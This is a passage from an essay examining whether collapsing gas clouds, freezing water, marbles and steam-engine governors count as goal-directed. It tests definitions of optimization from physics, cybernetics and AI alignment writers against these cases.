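The earlier collapse can withstand some disturbances but not others. If a nearby star warms the example cloud from 10 to 20 K, the Jeans mass at that density rises from 5.4 to about 15 solar masses. A cloud of six solar masses that was about to contract will then expand instead and may never form a star.

Rotation is a more common obstacle. A slowly turning cloud spins faster as it shrinks, because its angular momentum stays the same. Each time the gas halves its distance from the axis, gravity pulls it inward four times as hard, but the centrifugal force grows eightfold. Eventually the gas can get no closer to the axis. It can still fall parallel to the axis, so it flattens into a disk and keeps circling, much as James's filings stay pressed against the card.

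Real disks do feed their stars, because other processes carry the angular momentum away. *Physical Processes in Star Formation* describes how the rotating gas winds up magnetic field lines, which fling some of the gas outward at tens to hundreds of kilometres per second. The ejected gas takes angular momentum with it, which lets some of the rest fall inward. Simulations show these outflows starting as soon as a compact rotating object has formed, so the rotation that keeps gas from falling inward also seems to start the process that lets some of it fall.

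The magnetic field also works against the collapse, which would be strange if it were there to help a star form. Earlier on, magnetic pressure supports the gas against gravity and slows the formation of dense clouds. The outflows also blow away surrounding gas that might otherwise have joined the star. One could see the field's help as the cloud's way around the wall, but Romeo climbs because climbing leads to Juliet, and he would try something else if it didn't.

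A collapsing cloud may not have a single end state, because it can fragment. At a constant temperature, the Jeans mass falls as the density rises. If the example cloud becomes 100 times denser, its Jeans mass drops from 5.4 solar masses to about half a solar mass, so a cloud that began with one Jeans mass now contains ten, and parts of it can collapse separately. The astronomer Fred Hoyle proposed in 1953 that clouds break up repeatedly by this process. In nearly uniform gas, however, large ripples grow faster than small ones, so the whole cloud should collapse before its parts do. *The molecular cloud lifecycle* (2020) avoids this problem by starting with clouds that are already lumpy. Small lumps begin to collapse later than large ones but finish first because they are denser. Fragmentation ends when the fragments can no longer radiate away their heat, at a few times the mass of Jupiter.

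The timing of collapse also varies. *Collapsing molecular clouds with tracer particles* (2023) simulated turbulent clouds and followed marked parcels of gas into the dense knots where they ended up. The gas drifted at moderate density for much of the time, then fell in quickly, over about a tenth of a free-fall time. The knots collapsed at different times, spread evenly from a quarter of a free-fall time to the end of the run, at about one free-fall time. At the density of the worked example, they would collapse between 85,000 and 340,000 years after the start, and each final collapse would take about 34,000 years.

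How plastic collapse is therefore depends on how we describe the outcome. Small differences at the start will change the number of stars and their masses, but a huge range of clouds will end up with much of their gas in dense balls. Single stars also converge strongly. *Stellar models and stellar stability* notes that, for a given mass, a star's structure when it settles into steady hydrogen burning depends only on its composition and not on the details of how it formed, and calls this "a very fortunate circumstance" because those details are uncertain.

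### Where the history goes

The laws that govern the particles of a gas are reversible, so the exact position and velocity of everything at the end determine everything at the beginning. If many different clouds turn into the same kind of star, what happens to the differences between them?

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that whenever many starting states lead to a few final ones, the information about the starting state has moved elsewhere. Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules through from right to left but not from left to right, until all the gas is on the left. To someone who watches only the gas, it seems to seek the left chamber from any starting arrangement. But the demon has to record where each molecule comes from, so its memory ends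 up holding the information about the starting arrangement that the gas has lost. For the gas and the demon together, different starting states still lead to different final states.

Samengo states this in terms of *entropy*, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in, given what an observer tracks. The entropy of the gas falls, while that of the gas and demon together stays constant. She holds that a fall in entropy and goal-directed behaviour always go together, so whether a system has a goal depends on where the observer draws its boundary. In her account, only observers know anything, not the system's components.

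When a cloud collapses, radiation makes up for the gas's loss of entropy, as the demon's memory did. While the example cloud stays at 10 K, halving its radius leaves each molecule an eighth of the volume, which removes three bits of uncertainty about its position and so lowers the entropy of the gas. Pinochet and Sonnino (2026), in *Gravity, Entropy, and the Second Law*, explain that this does not break the second law of thermodynamics, by which the total entropy of an isolated system cannot decrease, because the contracting gas emits radiation that carries off more entropy than the gas loses. They infer this from the second law rather than calculating it for a particular cloud. Many different clouds become the same kind of star if only the gas is counted, but their endings still differ if the escaping light is included, because the light's directions, timing and energies depend on how the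 gas was moving.

The choice of boundary also affects how successful a system appears. Samengo remarks in her essay that species seem to improve because we count the survivors as the species and leave out the corpses. The simulation with marked parcels of gas openly used a similar selection. It traced backward only the gas that had ended up in dense knots, so all the gas in the sample converged by construction. If we defined "the cloud" as that gas alone, it would appear very efficient at forming stars.

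The argument is convincing about what convergence requires. It is the microscopic version of MathWorld's point that systems which lose no energy have no attractors. It is less convincing as a reason to think that goals depend on the observer. Whether a country's population is falling depends on where its borders are, but once they are fixed, the answer is the same for every observer. The boundary also matters in the same way for the cloud as for Romeo, who gives off heat on the way to Juliet, so we cannot use it to distinguish them.

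There are also goals that raise entropy. Someone who shuffles a new deck of cards before a game deliberately turns one known order into any of a vast number of unknown ones. On Samengo's account, this isn't goal-directed, because the deck's entropy doesn't fall. She could describe the goal as a broader state, "well mixed", which many decks reach, but the deck's entropy would still have gone up.

She does explain why people credit dogs with goals and not clouds. Observers attribute a purpose, she says, only when the source of the order is hidden or would take too much effort to model. A dog's brain is far too complicated to follow, so "it wants to bury the bone" is an easy and accurate way to predict what the dog will do. For a cloud, a few lines about gravity and pressure work better. But then whether observers attribute goals to a system depends on how hard it is to model, rather than on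 its fall in entropy. It would also follow that a dog would stop having goals for anyone who could easily model its whole brain, even though it would go on burying bones exactly as before.

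## Freezing water: measuring optimization

Samengo holds that falling entropy and goal-directed behaviour always go together. If so, freezing water should be highly goal-directed, because it loses a lot of entropy. Some writers on AI have proposed measuring *optimization*, roughly how strongly something steers toward certain outcomes, by how unlikely those outcomes would otherwise be. We can try their proposals on freezing water because chemists have measured how much entropy it loses.

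### How water freezes

Below 0 °C, ice has a lower *free energy* than liquid water. Free energy is the quantity that matter tends to minimise at a fixed temperature and pressure. But a glass of water can't turn into ice all at once. A few molecules have to form a tiny crystal first, a step called *nucleation*, and the surface between that crystal and the liquid costs energy. For a ball of ice with radius r, the change in free energy is

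ΔG = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³g,

where γ is the cost per unit of surface and g is the saving per unit of volume. The cost wins when r is small and the saving wins when r is large, with the turning point at r = 2γ/g. Crystals smaller than this melt, and larger ones grow. If γ is 0.03 joules per square metre, the critical radius at −20 °C is about 2.7 nanometres, which means that some 2,500 molecules have to come together by chance. At −1 °C the radius is 20 times larger. Very pure water can therefore stay liquid down to nearly −40 °C. Tap water usually freezes much sooner, because it contains specks of dust on which crystals form more easily.

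The speed of cooling also matters. In slowly cooled water, a molecule that joins the crystal in the wrong place has time to leave, so the crystal grows in an orderly way. If a microscopic droplet cools by about a million degrees per second, its molecules stop moving past one another before they can line up, and the droplet becomes a glass. The glass has more energy than ice would, but its molecules can't rearrange into ice without pushing their neighbours aside. They are stuck, like James's filings behind the card, until the glass warms enough for them to move.

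Engineers imitate slow cooling in an algorithm called *simulated annealing*. It makes random changes to a candidate solution, such as a delivery route, and at first accepts many changes that make the route longer. As a simulated temperature falls, it accepts fewer of them. If the temperature falls too fast, the algorithm gets stuck with a mediocre route. Simulated annealing is an optimization algorithm, so it is reasonable to ask whether the freezing it imitates is optimization too.

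### Optimization power in bits

The best-known measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks the possible outcomes by preference, then divides the number of outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred by the number of all possible outcomes. The optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. Getting the second-best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20.

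Now suppose we count ice as the preferred state of water. Water loses about 22 joules per mole per kelvin of entropy when it freezes. Dividing by the number of molecules in a mole, and then by k_B ln 2 to convert to bits, gives 3.8 bits per molecule. This means each molecule in the liquid has, in effect, 14 times as many arrangements open to it as a molecule in ice. A gram of water contains 3.3 × 10²² molecules, so freezing it counts as about 1.3 × 10²³ bits of optimization. Picking out one exact text of 150,000 characters, about the length of a long play, from all possible strings of that length made of 26 letters and a space takes about 710,000 bits. The figure for the gram of ice is more than 10¹⁷ times larger.

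Yudkowsky would not accept this use of the measure, because he reserves talk of optimization for cases where no simpler description works. If a coin always comes up heads, we can say so without attributing a desire to it. For him, optimization becomes a useful idea when we can't predict a system's steps in detail but can still predict a narrow outcome, even after we have disturbed the system. Ice meets that part of the test fairly well, since we can't follow the molecules but know the tray will freeze. It fails the test because "water freezes below zero" is a short and accurate mechanical description. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this criterion depends on the observer's knowledge, and remarks that a powerful enough mind could treat a human as moving parts. The requirement about descriptions, rather than the number of bits, therefore separates ice from a playwright, and it is open to the same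 objection as Samengo's account of dogs and clouds.

The score also depends on what we think would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposals, recommends replacing the plain count of outcomes with a default probability distribution, such as the probabilities we would expect if the optimizer did nothing. A robot that tidies a room scores 11 bits if the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without it.

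The score for ice depends heavily on the choice of default. The figure of 10²³ bits comes from giving every arrangement of the molecules equal weight. But at −10 °C, arrangements with less energy are more probable. Ice has about 220 joules per mole less free energy than liquid water at that temperature, so a gram of water is more likely to be frozen than liquid by a factor of 2 to the power of 5 × 10²¹. If we use these probabilities as the default, ice scores almost zero. A gram of water that is still liquid at −10 °C would score 5 × 10²¹ bits if we counted liquid as the preferred state, even though it stays liquid only because it has no crystal from which ice can grow.

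The measure also doesn't reflect how hard an outcome was to reach. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared a climber on a single hill with one who finds the highest of many peaks. If the two landscapes are the same size, both climbers score the same, though the second seems more capable. Yudkowsky answered that the measure was not meant to describe the landscape as a particular searcher encounters it. That is fair, but the landscape determines whether water ends up as a crystal or a glass.

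### Who pays for the order

Freezing water creates order only by creating disorder elsewhere, which might seem to disqualify it as an optimizer. Freezing releases about 6,000 joules of heat per mole, and the surroundings gain entropy equal to the heat divided by their absolute temperature. At −10 °C, or 263 K, they gain 22.8 joules per kelvin, slightly more than the 22 that the water loses. At +10 °C they would gain only 21.2, so total entropy would fall. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, so the water stays liquid.

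But any optimizer that reduces entropy in one place has to increase it somewhere else. Yudkowsky imagines a switch whose position decides whether the world is saved. Forcing it into the right position means getting rid of at least one bit of entropy, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. We care a great deal about the switch and not at all about the photon, so by our preferences the world has become more orderly.

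Daniel C's *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* lists three ways an agent can reduce a system's disorder. It can release heat into its environment, record the disorder in its own memory, as Maxwell's demon does, or use information it already has. As an example of the third, suppose a note records whether a coin shows heads or tails, and someone reads the note and turns the coin over if it shows tails. The coin's entropy falls from one bit to zero. Nothing else has to become more disordered, because the coin and the note matched beforehand and contained only one bit between them. Freezing water only releases heat. No part of it records where the molecules are, whereas the demon and the person with the note both have records of what they act on. Counting bits misses this difference because it measures only how much disorder disappeared.

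Ice would still count as highly optimized under a more objective kind of entropy. Daniel C favours *algorithmic entropy*, roughly the length of the shortest computer program that could print a complete description of a state. A state's algorithmic entropy doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about it, though it does depend, usually only slightly, on the choice of programming language. Ice scores low on this measure because a crystal is repetitive, so a short program can print much of its structure.

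### Flint's optimizing systems

In the essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), AI alignment researcher Alex Flint focuses mainly on whether a system still reaches its final state after a disturbance, whereas Yudkowsky measures how improbable that state is. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and keeps tending toward the same targets despite perturbations. Flint applies this definition to a whole physical system, without first dividing it into an optimizer and what it works on.

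One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². If each step is 0.05 times the slope, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, on the way to 1.414. If x is changed to 1.8 mid-run, the next step brings it back to 1.354. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The basin of attraction is large but limited, so Flint's claim that any starting number will do is too strong. A guess of −1 leads to the negative root, and with these steps a guess of 10 jumps to −186 and then diverges.

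Flint also counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, so the marble qualifies too. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Billiard balls rolling around a table are not one either, because moving one ball changes where they all stop. A tree is an optimizing system, because it grows toward full size from a seed or a sapling and can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down.

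Freezing water seems to qualify easily as an optimizing system. In a freezer at −10 °C, the basin includes every possible arrangement of the molecules in a tray of liquid water, and the target set is the far smaller set of arrangements that are ice. Stirring the water or melting a corner of the ice only delays freezing.

However, Flint wants the system to be closed, with everything relevant inside it. If we seal the tray in a box with enough cold air to freeze the water, the total entropy rises, so the contents of the box have more possible arrangements at the end than at the start, and the target set is not smaller. The same is true of the tree, which Flint imagines in a sealed cube of soil and air 100 metres across. Flint suggests assuming an outside power source, or looking only at a limited period of time. The first suggestion works if we also assume somewhere outside for the waste heat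 to go. But then the ice has a smaller target set again, as well as the tree, because both become more ordered by releasing heat into their surroundings.

Flint is willing to include simple systems, and ranks optimizing systems along three dimensions. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large they can be. Gravity takes a ball to the bottom of a valley, but a fence will stop it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the fence. For Flint, the systems with and without the robot differ in degree. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, since changing a single bit of the robot's memory might disable it. Ice in a freezer can recover from any rearrangement of its molecules, but it melts if the freezer loses power.

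*Duality* is how clearly we can separate the part of a system that optimizes from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase has high duality. A tree has hardly any, since its DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cells, and natural selection isn't part of the system. Ice has none, but because a tree has so little, low duality cannot be what makes a system a mere physical process.

*Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it as robust as before. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the vase to the other side of the room, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to the top of a hill. This looks like the most useful of the three for separating Romeo from the filings, because it suggests that something inside the system represents the target. Crystals, however, can be retargeted a little. In 1998 the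 makers of the HIV drug ritonavir found that it had begun to crystallise in a new, less soluble form, and traces of these crystals were enough to turn later batches into the same form. The seed seems only to select among a few existing resting places, whereas the robot could take the vase to any of a vast number of places. We therefore have to compare how many targets are available, as well as whether the target can change.

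### How small is a small target?

Some readers objected that Flint's definition includes nearly everything. Leaves rot, people age and die, and a hot rock cools to air temperature, each from a great many starting points. Flint replied that in such cases entropy is increasing and the supposed target is almost as big as the whole space of possibilities. Most ways of dividing energy between a rock and the air give them nearly the same temperature, so equal temperature is not a small target. For the same reason, Flint says that the universe, which is heading for maximum disorder, is at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

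The reply excludes too much. When a ball comes to rest in a valley, friction has turned its motion into heat, and there are vastly more ways to spread that energy among the atoms of the ball and the ground than to keep it in the ball's motion. If we count the states of all these atoms, entropy rises here too. If we count only the ball's position, the target is small, but then we could just as well count only the rock's temperature. Flint conceded in the discussion that the billiard table qualifies if the target is that all the balls are at rest.

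The underlying problem is that Flint never gives a measure for "small". A target set with one configuration fewer than its basin is smaller, but a system that reached it would be unimpressive. We could use the ratio of the two sizes, but it depends on how we describe the system. Suppose we add 100 binary dummy variables to a model and a rule that sets them all to zero at the first step. The basin becomes 2¹⁰⁰ times as large and the target stays the same size, so the system appears to gain 100 bits of optimization even though only our description of it has changed.

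One reply is to use the simplest adequate description, although which description is simplest may depend on the language used. Flint's requirement to count arrangements of atoms helps more, because it rules out variables that exist only in the description, but it leaves open which atoms to include. A real computer that wipes a large memory would still score higher than one that wipes a small memory, though its task is no harder.

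The definition may also exclude too much. A program could minimise (x² − 2)² by algebra, setting the slope to zero and solving for x. Most people would call this optimization, but the program never moves gradually toward an answer, and overwriting a number halfway through would probably ruin the result. We can still treat the computer's memory before and after the calculation as start and end points, but the system then has very little of the robustness that Flint emphasizes, less than a tray of water has.

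### Eaters and gliders

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar tried to make the definition exact in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). They used John Conway's Game of Life, a world simple enough to specify completely. It is an infinite grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead.

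A *glider* is a small pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. If something knocks it off course, it doesn't return, so Krakovna and Kumar compare it to the satellite. A *block*, four live cells in a square, stays as it is until something hits it. An *eater* absorbs gliders that arrive from the right direction and then regains its shape. It therefore ends up alone on the board from many starting positions, as the ball ends up at the bottom of the valley. Krakovna and Kumar also imagine a mobile eater that goes looking for patterns to consume, which they compare to the ball with a robot.

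In their definition, a pattern is robust for a property within a set of contexts if the board eventually has that property whichever of those contexts surrounds the pattern at the start. A context can include future disturbances, such as a glider on course to hit the pattern. A system looks more like an optimizer when it is robust to more disturbances and for a more restrictive property. A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if a small change can make it achieve any of those goals within the same set of contexts. For example, rotating a glider gun, which fires gliders endlessly, can aim it at any quarter of the board.

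Two of their findings bear on Flint's definition. The first is that robustness and retargetability may conflict. If a small change can give a pattern a new target, that change will happen by accident in some contexts. For example, a pattern that works as a computer will compute something else if a stray glider alters its input.

Second, they had to drop one of their own examples. They had counted the empty board as an optimizing system because a few scattered cells added to it soon die out. They then realised that the same is true of any finite pattern if the extra cells are far enough away. A lone cell in a distant corner dies at the next step whether the pattern in the middle is an eater or a block, so every finite pattern would be an optimizing system. The exact definition also left Flint's main gap open. Krakovna and Kumar considered several ways to measure the size of a property, including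 counting boards and using the length of its shortest description, but did not settle on one.

### Bottle caps and livers

The distant cell suggests giving a pattern credit only for what would not have happened without it, but there was already a well-known argument against defining optimization this way. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan (2018) considers definitions on which a system optimizes for something to the extent that there is more of it than there would be if the system were absent or did something random. A cap on a bottle of water keeps the water in far more reliably than no cap, or a cap with a hole in it. By such a definition the cap is optimizing for water in the bottle, but it is just a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Filan credits the example to Abram Demski.

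The bottle cap problem also arises with freezing. A glass of very clean water can stay liquid at −10 °C for a long time, but it freezes if someone drops in a speck of ice. Without the speck there would be no ice, so a definition that credits an object with whatever would not happen without it would credit the speck with arranging more than 10²⁴ molecules.

Yudkowsky can reply that "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap than one in terms of optimization. Filan is uneasy about that, since a program that pursues something badly, but in ways predictable from its code, should surely still count as an optimizer. Filan therefore adds a case in which the mechanical description is not simple. A person's liver is very complicated, and without it the person would die and earn no money. It is hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would raise the person's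 bank balance by much, but it would be absurd to say that the liver is optimizing for money.

Flint replies that the bottle has no target smaller than its basin, because the water stays where it is and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. This answer holds up even if we enlarge the basin to include water outside the bottle, because an ordinary cap would not bring that water in. Flint rejects the question of whether the liver is the optimizer, because the person and the economy together form an optimizing system. Flint compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

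The second answer does little to solve the problem that prompted the argument. Filan wanted a way to inspect a trained program and find out, before anyone runs it, whether it is itself an optimizer. That question is about one part of a larger system, and Flint's definition does not answer it.

Filan later found that the same definitions also exclude some things that are optimizing. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go and thinking hard about each move while a famous master, Shin Jinseo, stands unnoticed behind the chair. If Filan vanished or started playing badly, Shin would take over and do better. Filan's presence therefore makes winning less likely, but Filan is still optimizing to win, because Filan chooses moves by imagining what would follow from each one, which a bottle cap or a speck of ice doesn't do.

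### Later attempts

Nobody has turned that observation into an agreed definition. In a later review of the bottle-cap essay, Filan wrote that he knew of no definition that would let people tell whether a system is an optimizer from how it works.

Yudkowsky's bit count uses only the order of outcomes, so reaching the second-best of three outcomes scores the same whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include how good the outcomes are by measuring each against the worst one. But adding a disaster with no chance of happening can then make the score arbitrarily low, because almost all the credit goes to avoiding that disaster. Another proposal gives different scores when the same preferences are expressed on a different scale. The review ends without a measure that avoids both faults.

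*Defining optimization*, a page by the agent-theory research group Dovetail, also reports that optimization has no accepted formal definition. It accepts the conclusion Nagel found useless, that attractors are optimizers, but calls them boring and says the more interesting optimizers are agents. This position is consistent and avoids having to exclude ice and marbles from the definition of optimization, but the equilibrium problem remains because the definition of "agent" now has to exclude them.

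## A steam-engine governor: feedback

The equilibrium problem also arises for machines built to hold something steady, and machines have the advantage that we can disconnect their parts one at a time. The classic example is the centrifugal governor, which James Watt fitted to a steam engine in 1788. A single engine might drive all the machinery in a mill. When workers disconnected some of the machines, the load fell and the engine sped up, and when they reconnected them, it slowed down. The governor corrected the speed automatically, so nobody had to stand at the steam valve all day to do it.

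A belt or a set of gears connects the engine to an upright spindle, so the spindle turns faster when the engine does. Two hinged arms hang from the top of the spindle, each with a heavy ball at the end. As the spindle turns, the balls swing outward and upward like the seats on a fairground swing ride. The rising arms pull a collar up the spindle, and a lever connects the collar to the throttle valve in the steam pipe. If the engine speeds up, the balls rise, the valve closes a little, and the engine gets less steam. If the engine slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens.

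In the simplest design, the balls settle at a distance h = g/ω² below the hinge, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. Their weight doesn't affect this distance. At 60 turns a minute they hang about 25 centimetres below the hinge, and at 66 turns about 20.5. A 10 percent increase in speed raises them by more than 4 centimetres, which is enough to work a valve.

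A flaw in this design makes an engine settle at a slightly lower speed under a heavy load than under a light one. A heavy load needs the valve further open, but the valve stays further open only if the balls stay lower, and they stay lower only if the engine turns more slowly.

### The same equation

Suppose a new load would slow the engine by 10 turns a minute if the valve stayed where it was. The governor opens the valve in proportion to the shortfall, admitting enough steam to restore 9 turns a minute for each one that remains lost. If x is the remaining shortfall, then x = 10 − 9x, so x = 1 turn a minute. The *loop gain*, which is 9 here, is the correction produced by one unit of error after it passes once around the loop. With a loop gain of G, a disturbance d leaves an error of d/(1 + G).

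A marble under a steady push does the same thing. If the force pulling it back is k times its distance from the centre, a push of strength F leaves it resting a distance F/k from the centre. In the bowl with a radius of 10 centimetres, a sideways push of a tenth of the marble's weight holds it 1 centimetre off centre. A more sharply curved bowl has a larger k, just as a more sensitive governor has a larger G.

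The governed engine and the marble also approach their resting points in the same way. An ungoverned engine responds to a load gradually, roughly according to τ dx/dt = d − x, where τ measures how slowly it responds. The governor changes this to τ dx/dt = d − (1 + G)x. If the bowl is full of syrup, so that the marble's momentum hardly matters, the marble obeys an equation of the same form, c dx/dt = F − kx, where c measures the drag.

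An *integral* controller improves on Watt's design by eliminating the error completely. Its correction grows at a rate of K times the error. If u is the correction so far and the engine responds at once, then x = d − u and du/dt = Kx, which gives dx/dt = −Kx, the coffee equation again. The error decays to zero because the accumulated correction comes to equal the disturbance. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in an 1868 paper on governors, reserved the word "governor" for devices of this kind and called the proportional ones "moderators". Some bacteria also use integral control.

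Integral control isn't enough to give a system a goal. The marble in syrup has integral control of its speed, yet nobody thinks its goal is to stand still. It lacks integral control of its position, since a steady push keeps it off centre. But when the push begins, the marble starts to move, and its displacement grows for as long as it keeps moving. The force pulling it back grows too, until it exactly cancels the push and the marble stops. This happens for any steady push that doesn't send the marble over the rim. It counts as integral control of speed because the force depends on displacement, which is accumulated speed.

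Since the equations match, any difference between the governor and the marble has to be in something the equations leave out. The difference could be that the engine has its own supply of energy, that the governor senses the speed through a belt that someone could remove, or that an operator can choose a different speed.

### Where the energy comes from

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's short essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) launched cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of wartime work by Wiener, a mathematician, and Bigelow, an engineer, on an unsuccessful device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The essay uses a series of distinctions to classify all behaviour, in both machines and organisms, and considers energy first.

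Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for it. It is *passive* if the energy comes directly from whatever is acting on the object, as when someone throws a stone, or if the object only controls energy that stays outside it. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise it is random. The goal must be a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to another object or event. A clock is orderly but not purposeful, because it runs toward no final condition.

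Purposeful behaviour involves *feedback* if signals from the goal keep correcting it along the way. A target-seeking torpedo uses feedback, but a snake striking at a frog does not, because the strike is over before anything the snake sees could alter it. Feedback behaviour is *predictive* if it is aimed at where the goal will be. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

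The marble fails the first step because all its energy comes from the hand that lifted or flicked it. This deals quickly with the equilibrium problem, but energy is a poor test of purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues give the soaring flight of a bird as an example of passive behaviour. By that standard, a vulture gliding toward a carcass on rising air would have no purpose until it flapped its wings. The Sun supplies its own energy and corrects its own temperature, so it passes the first step.

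The governor is also passive by this definition, because it only controls the steam. The engine, boiler and governor together are active, but so is an engine without a governor. Warren McCulloch, an early cybernetician, dismissed energy as "immaterial" in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, because what went round the circuit was information.

When someone pushes a marble up the side of a bowl, the push provides the energy that brings the marble back. A governor needs only enough force to move a valve, and the valve releases far more power from the boiler. The separate energy source matters mainly because it lets a weak signal from a sensor direct a strong action.

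### A car chasing a man

The second step, from active to purposeful, was more difficult. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their phrase "may be interpreted" was vague, and defended the concept of purpose by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to the mouth, but not which muscles to contract.

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked nearly every part of this account in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He pointed out that the essay's definition of behaviour, any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, includes a motionless object with other things moving around it. He also noted that the essay never defines the "correlation" an object is supposed to reach with its goal. In the ordinary sense, any two things that stand in some mutual relation are correlated, which makes goals very easy to reach.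 For example, a clock that happens to run down at the stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve reaches a definite correlation in time with another event.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. Their best argument, which *The Engineering of Purpose* uses as an epigraph, is about a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver.

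A man chased by a car should take cover whether or not it has a driver. Taylor answered that purposive behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief, perhaps an unconscious one, that the behaviour will bring it about. That would exclude the marble, but also the driverless car. His more damaging objection was that we cannot identify a machine's goal without implicitly bringing in some human's purpose. The car's chase would look the same whether its goal was to hit the man or to keep his image in the middle of its camera.

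Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that both sides had largely accepted the concept on intuitive grounds. This was a serious gap. If feedback means only a loop in which two quantities change each other, the marble has it too, since its displacement changes the force on it and the force changes its displacement.

### Covering the sensor

The engineer William Powers developed a test for finding a system's goal and deciding whether it has a real control loop. He thought psychologists had misread Wiener's diagrams. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argued that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does. It varies its actions as needed to keep the sensed quantity near a reference value.

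Powers (1995), in *Controlled versus controlling; a tutorial*, describes the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses which quantity the system is controlling, disturbs it, and works out from physics how far the quantity would move if nothing opposed the disturbance. If it moves at most a tenth as far, something is opposing the disturbance, and the experimenter checks that the opposition comes from the system. Then the experimenter stops the system from sensing the quantity, for instance with a blindfold. If the opposition disappears, the system was controlling that quantity. If it continues, the guess was wrong.

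In one of the 1978 experiments, a person watched four bars of light moving up and down on a screen and held one control stick. An independent random disturbance pushed each bar. The stick moved all four bars at once, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. Powers asked the person to choose one bar and hold it still. The chosen bar stayed nearly still while the others wandered. When a strip of cardboard hid that bar, it began to wander too, but hiding the others had no effect. A practised person behaved like a controller with a loop gain of at least 30, leaving about 3 percent of the disturbance uncorrected.

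The same person could instead hold two bars level with each other, or keep three in a straight line. Powers counted 16 aspects of the display that a person could control, though only one at a time with a single stick. Someone watching only the stick could hardly have guessed which one the person was controlling. The test therefore answers much of Taylor's objection. We can find out whether the driverless car is chasing the man or his image by putting a mirror in front of the camera.

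The test does not always identify a system's goal. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, applies it to Mr. Smith, who is walking down the street, perhaps for exercise. If we offer him a lift and he accepts, exercise was probably not his goal. If he refuses, he might be exercising, or he might distrust strangers with cars. A disturbance can rule out only the goals it would have upset, and the experimenter has to think of the right goal before testing it.

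The marble does quite well on the first half of the test. A light, steady push that would send it right across a table moves it only a centimetre in the bowl. The bowl provides this opposition, if we count it as part of the system. But the same slope both responds to the marble's position and pushes it back. We can't remove the response and keep the push, and the same is true of a star.

If we take off the belt that drives the governor, the balls sink, the valve opens wide, and the engine races. The steam, lever and valve still work, but nothing connects them to the engine's speed. We can also give the governor a false reading. If a small motor turns the spindle at 66 turns a minute while the engine is doing 60, the valve closes and the engine slows down, even though its speed was correct. We can't do the same to a marble, because its motion doesn't depend on a measurement of its position.

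Nagel's disconnected governor differs from Bedau's smashed bowl, though the two had seemed alike. Taking off the governor's belt breaks the link but leaves the means of correction intact, whereas smashing the bowl destroys both.

The kidneys regulate the blood's concentration through feedback, as the governor regulates the engine's speed. When the blood gets too concentrated, cells in the brain release the hormone vasopressin, which makes the kidneys retain water. Alcohol suppresses the hormone, so people who have been drinking pass too much water and become dehydrated even though their kidneys are healthy. Having a sensor that can be cut off or deceived therefore distinguishes the blood from the marble, which none of the six conditions Bedau examined did.

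If having a sensor is sufficient for having a goal, then some unlikely systems also have goals. Suppose a piece of driftwood in a rock pool happens to float up and block the inlet whenever the water gets too high. Lifting the wood by hand gives the pool a false signal, just as the small motor gives the governor one, and the pool stops filling while it is still low. By this criterion, the pool has a goal. That seems hard to accept, though it is less absurd than saying that a marble has one, because the pool would do the wrong thing in response to a false signal.

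### Changing the set point

A driver can change a car's cruising speed by pressing a button. *The Things We Do* describes how the cruise control compares a signal from the speedometer with one representing the chosen speed and uses the difference to adjust the fuel. Changing the second signal changes the goal without changing the rest of the machine.

An adjustable set point is a poor way to tell feedback systems from the rest. We can change a cruise control's set point by pressing a button, while to change the marble's resting place we have to slide the bowl, moving the whole surface that pushes the marble about. But Watt's governor has no button either. To make the engine run faster, the operator has to change the length of a rod or put a weight on the collar, which alters the same linkage that makes the corrections. In this respect the governor is closer to the marble than to the cruise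 control.

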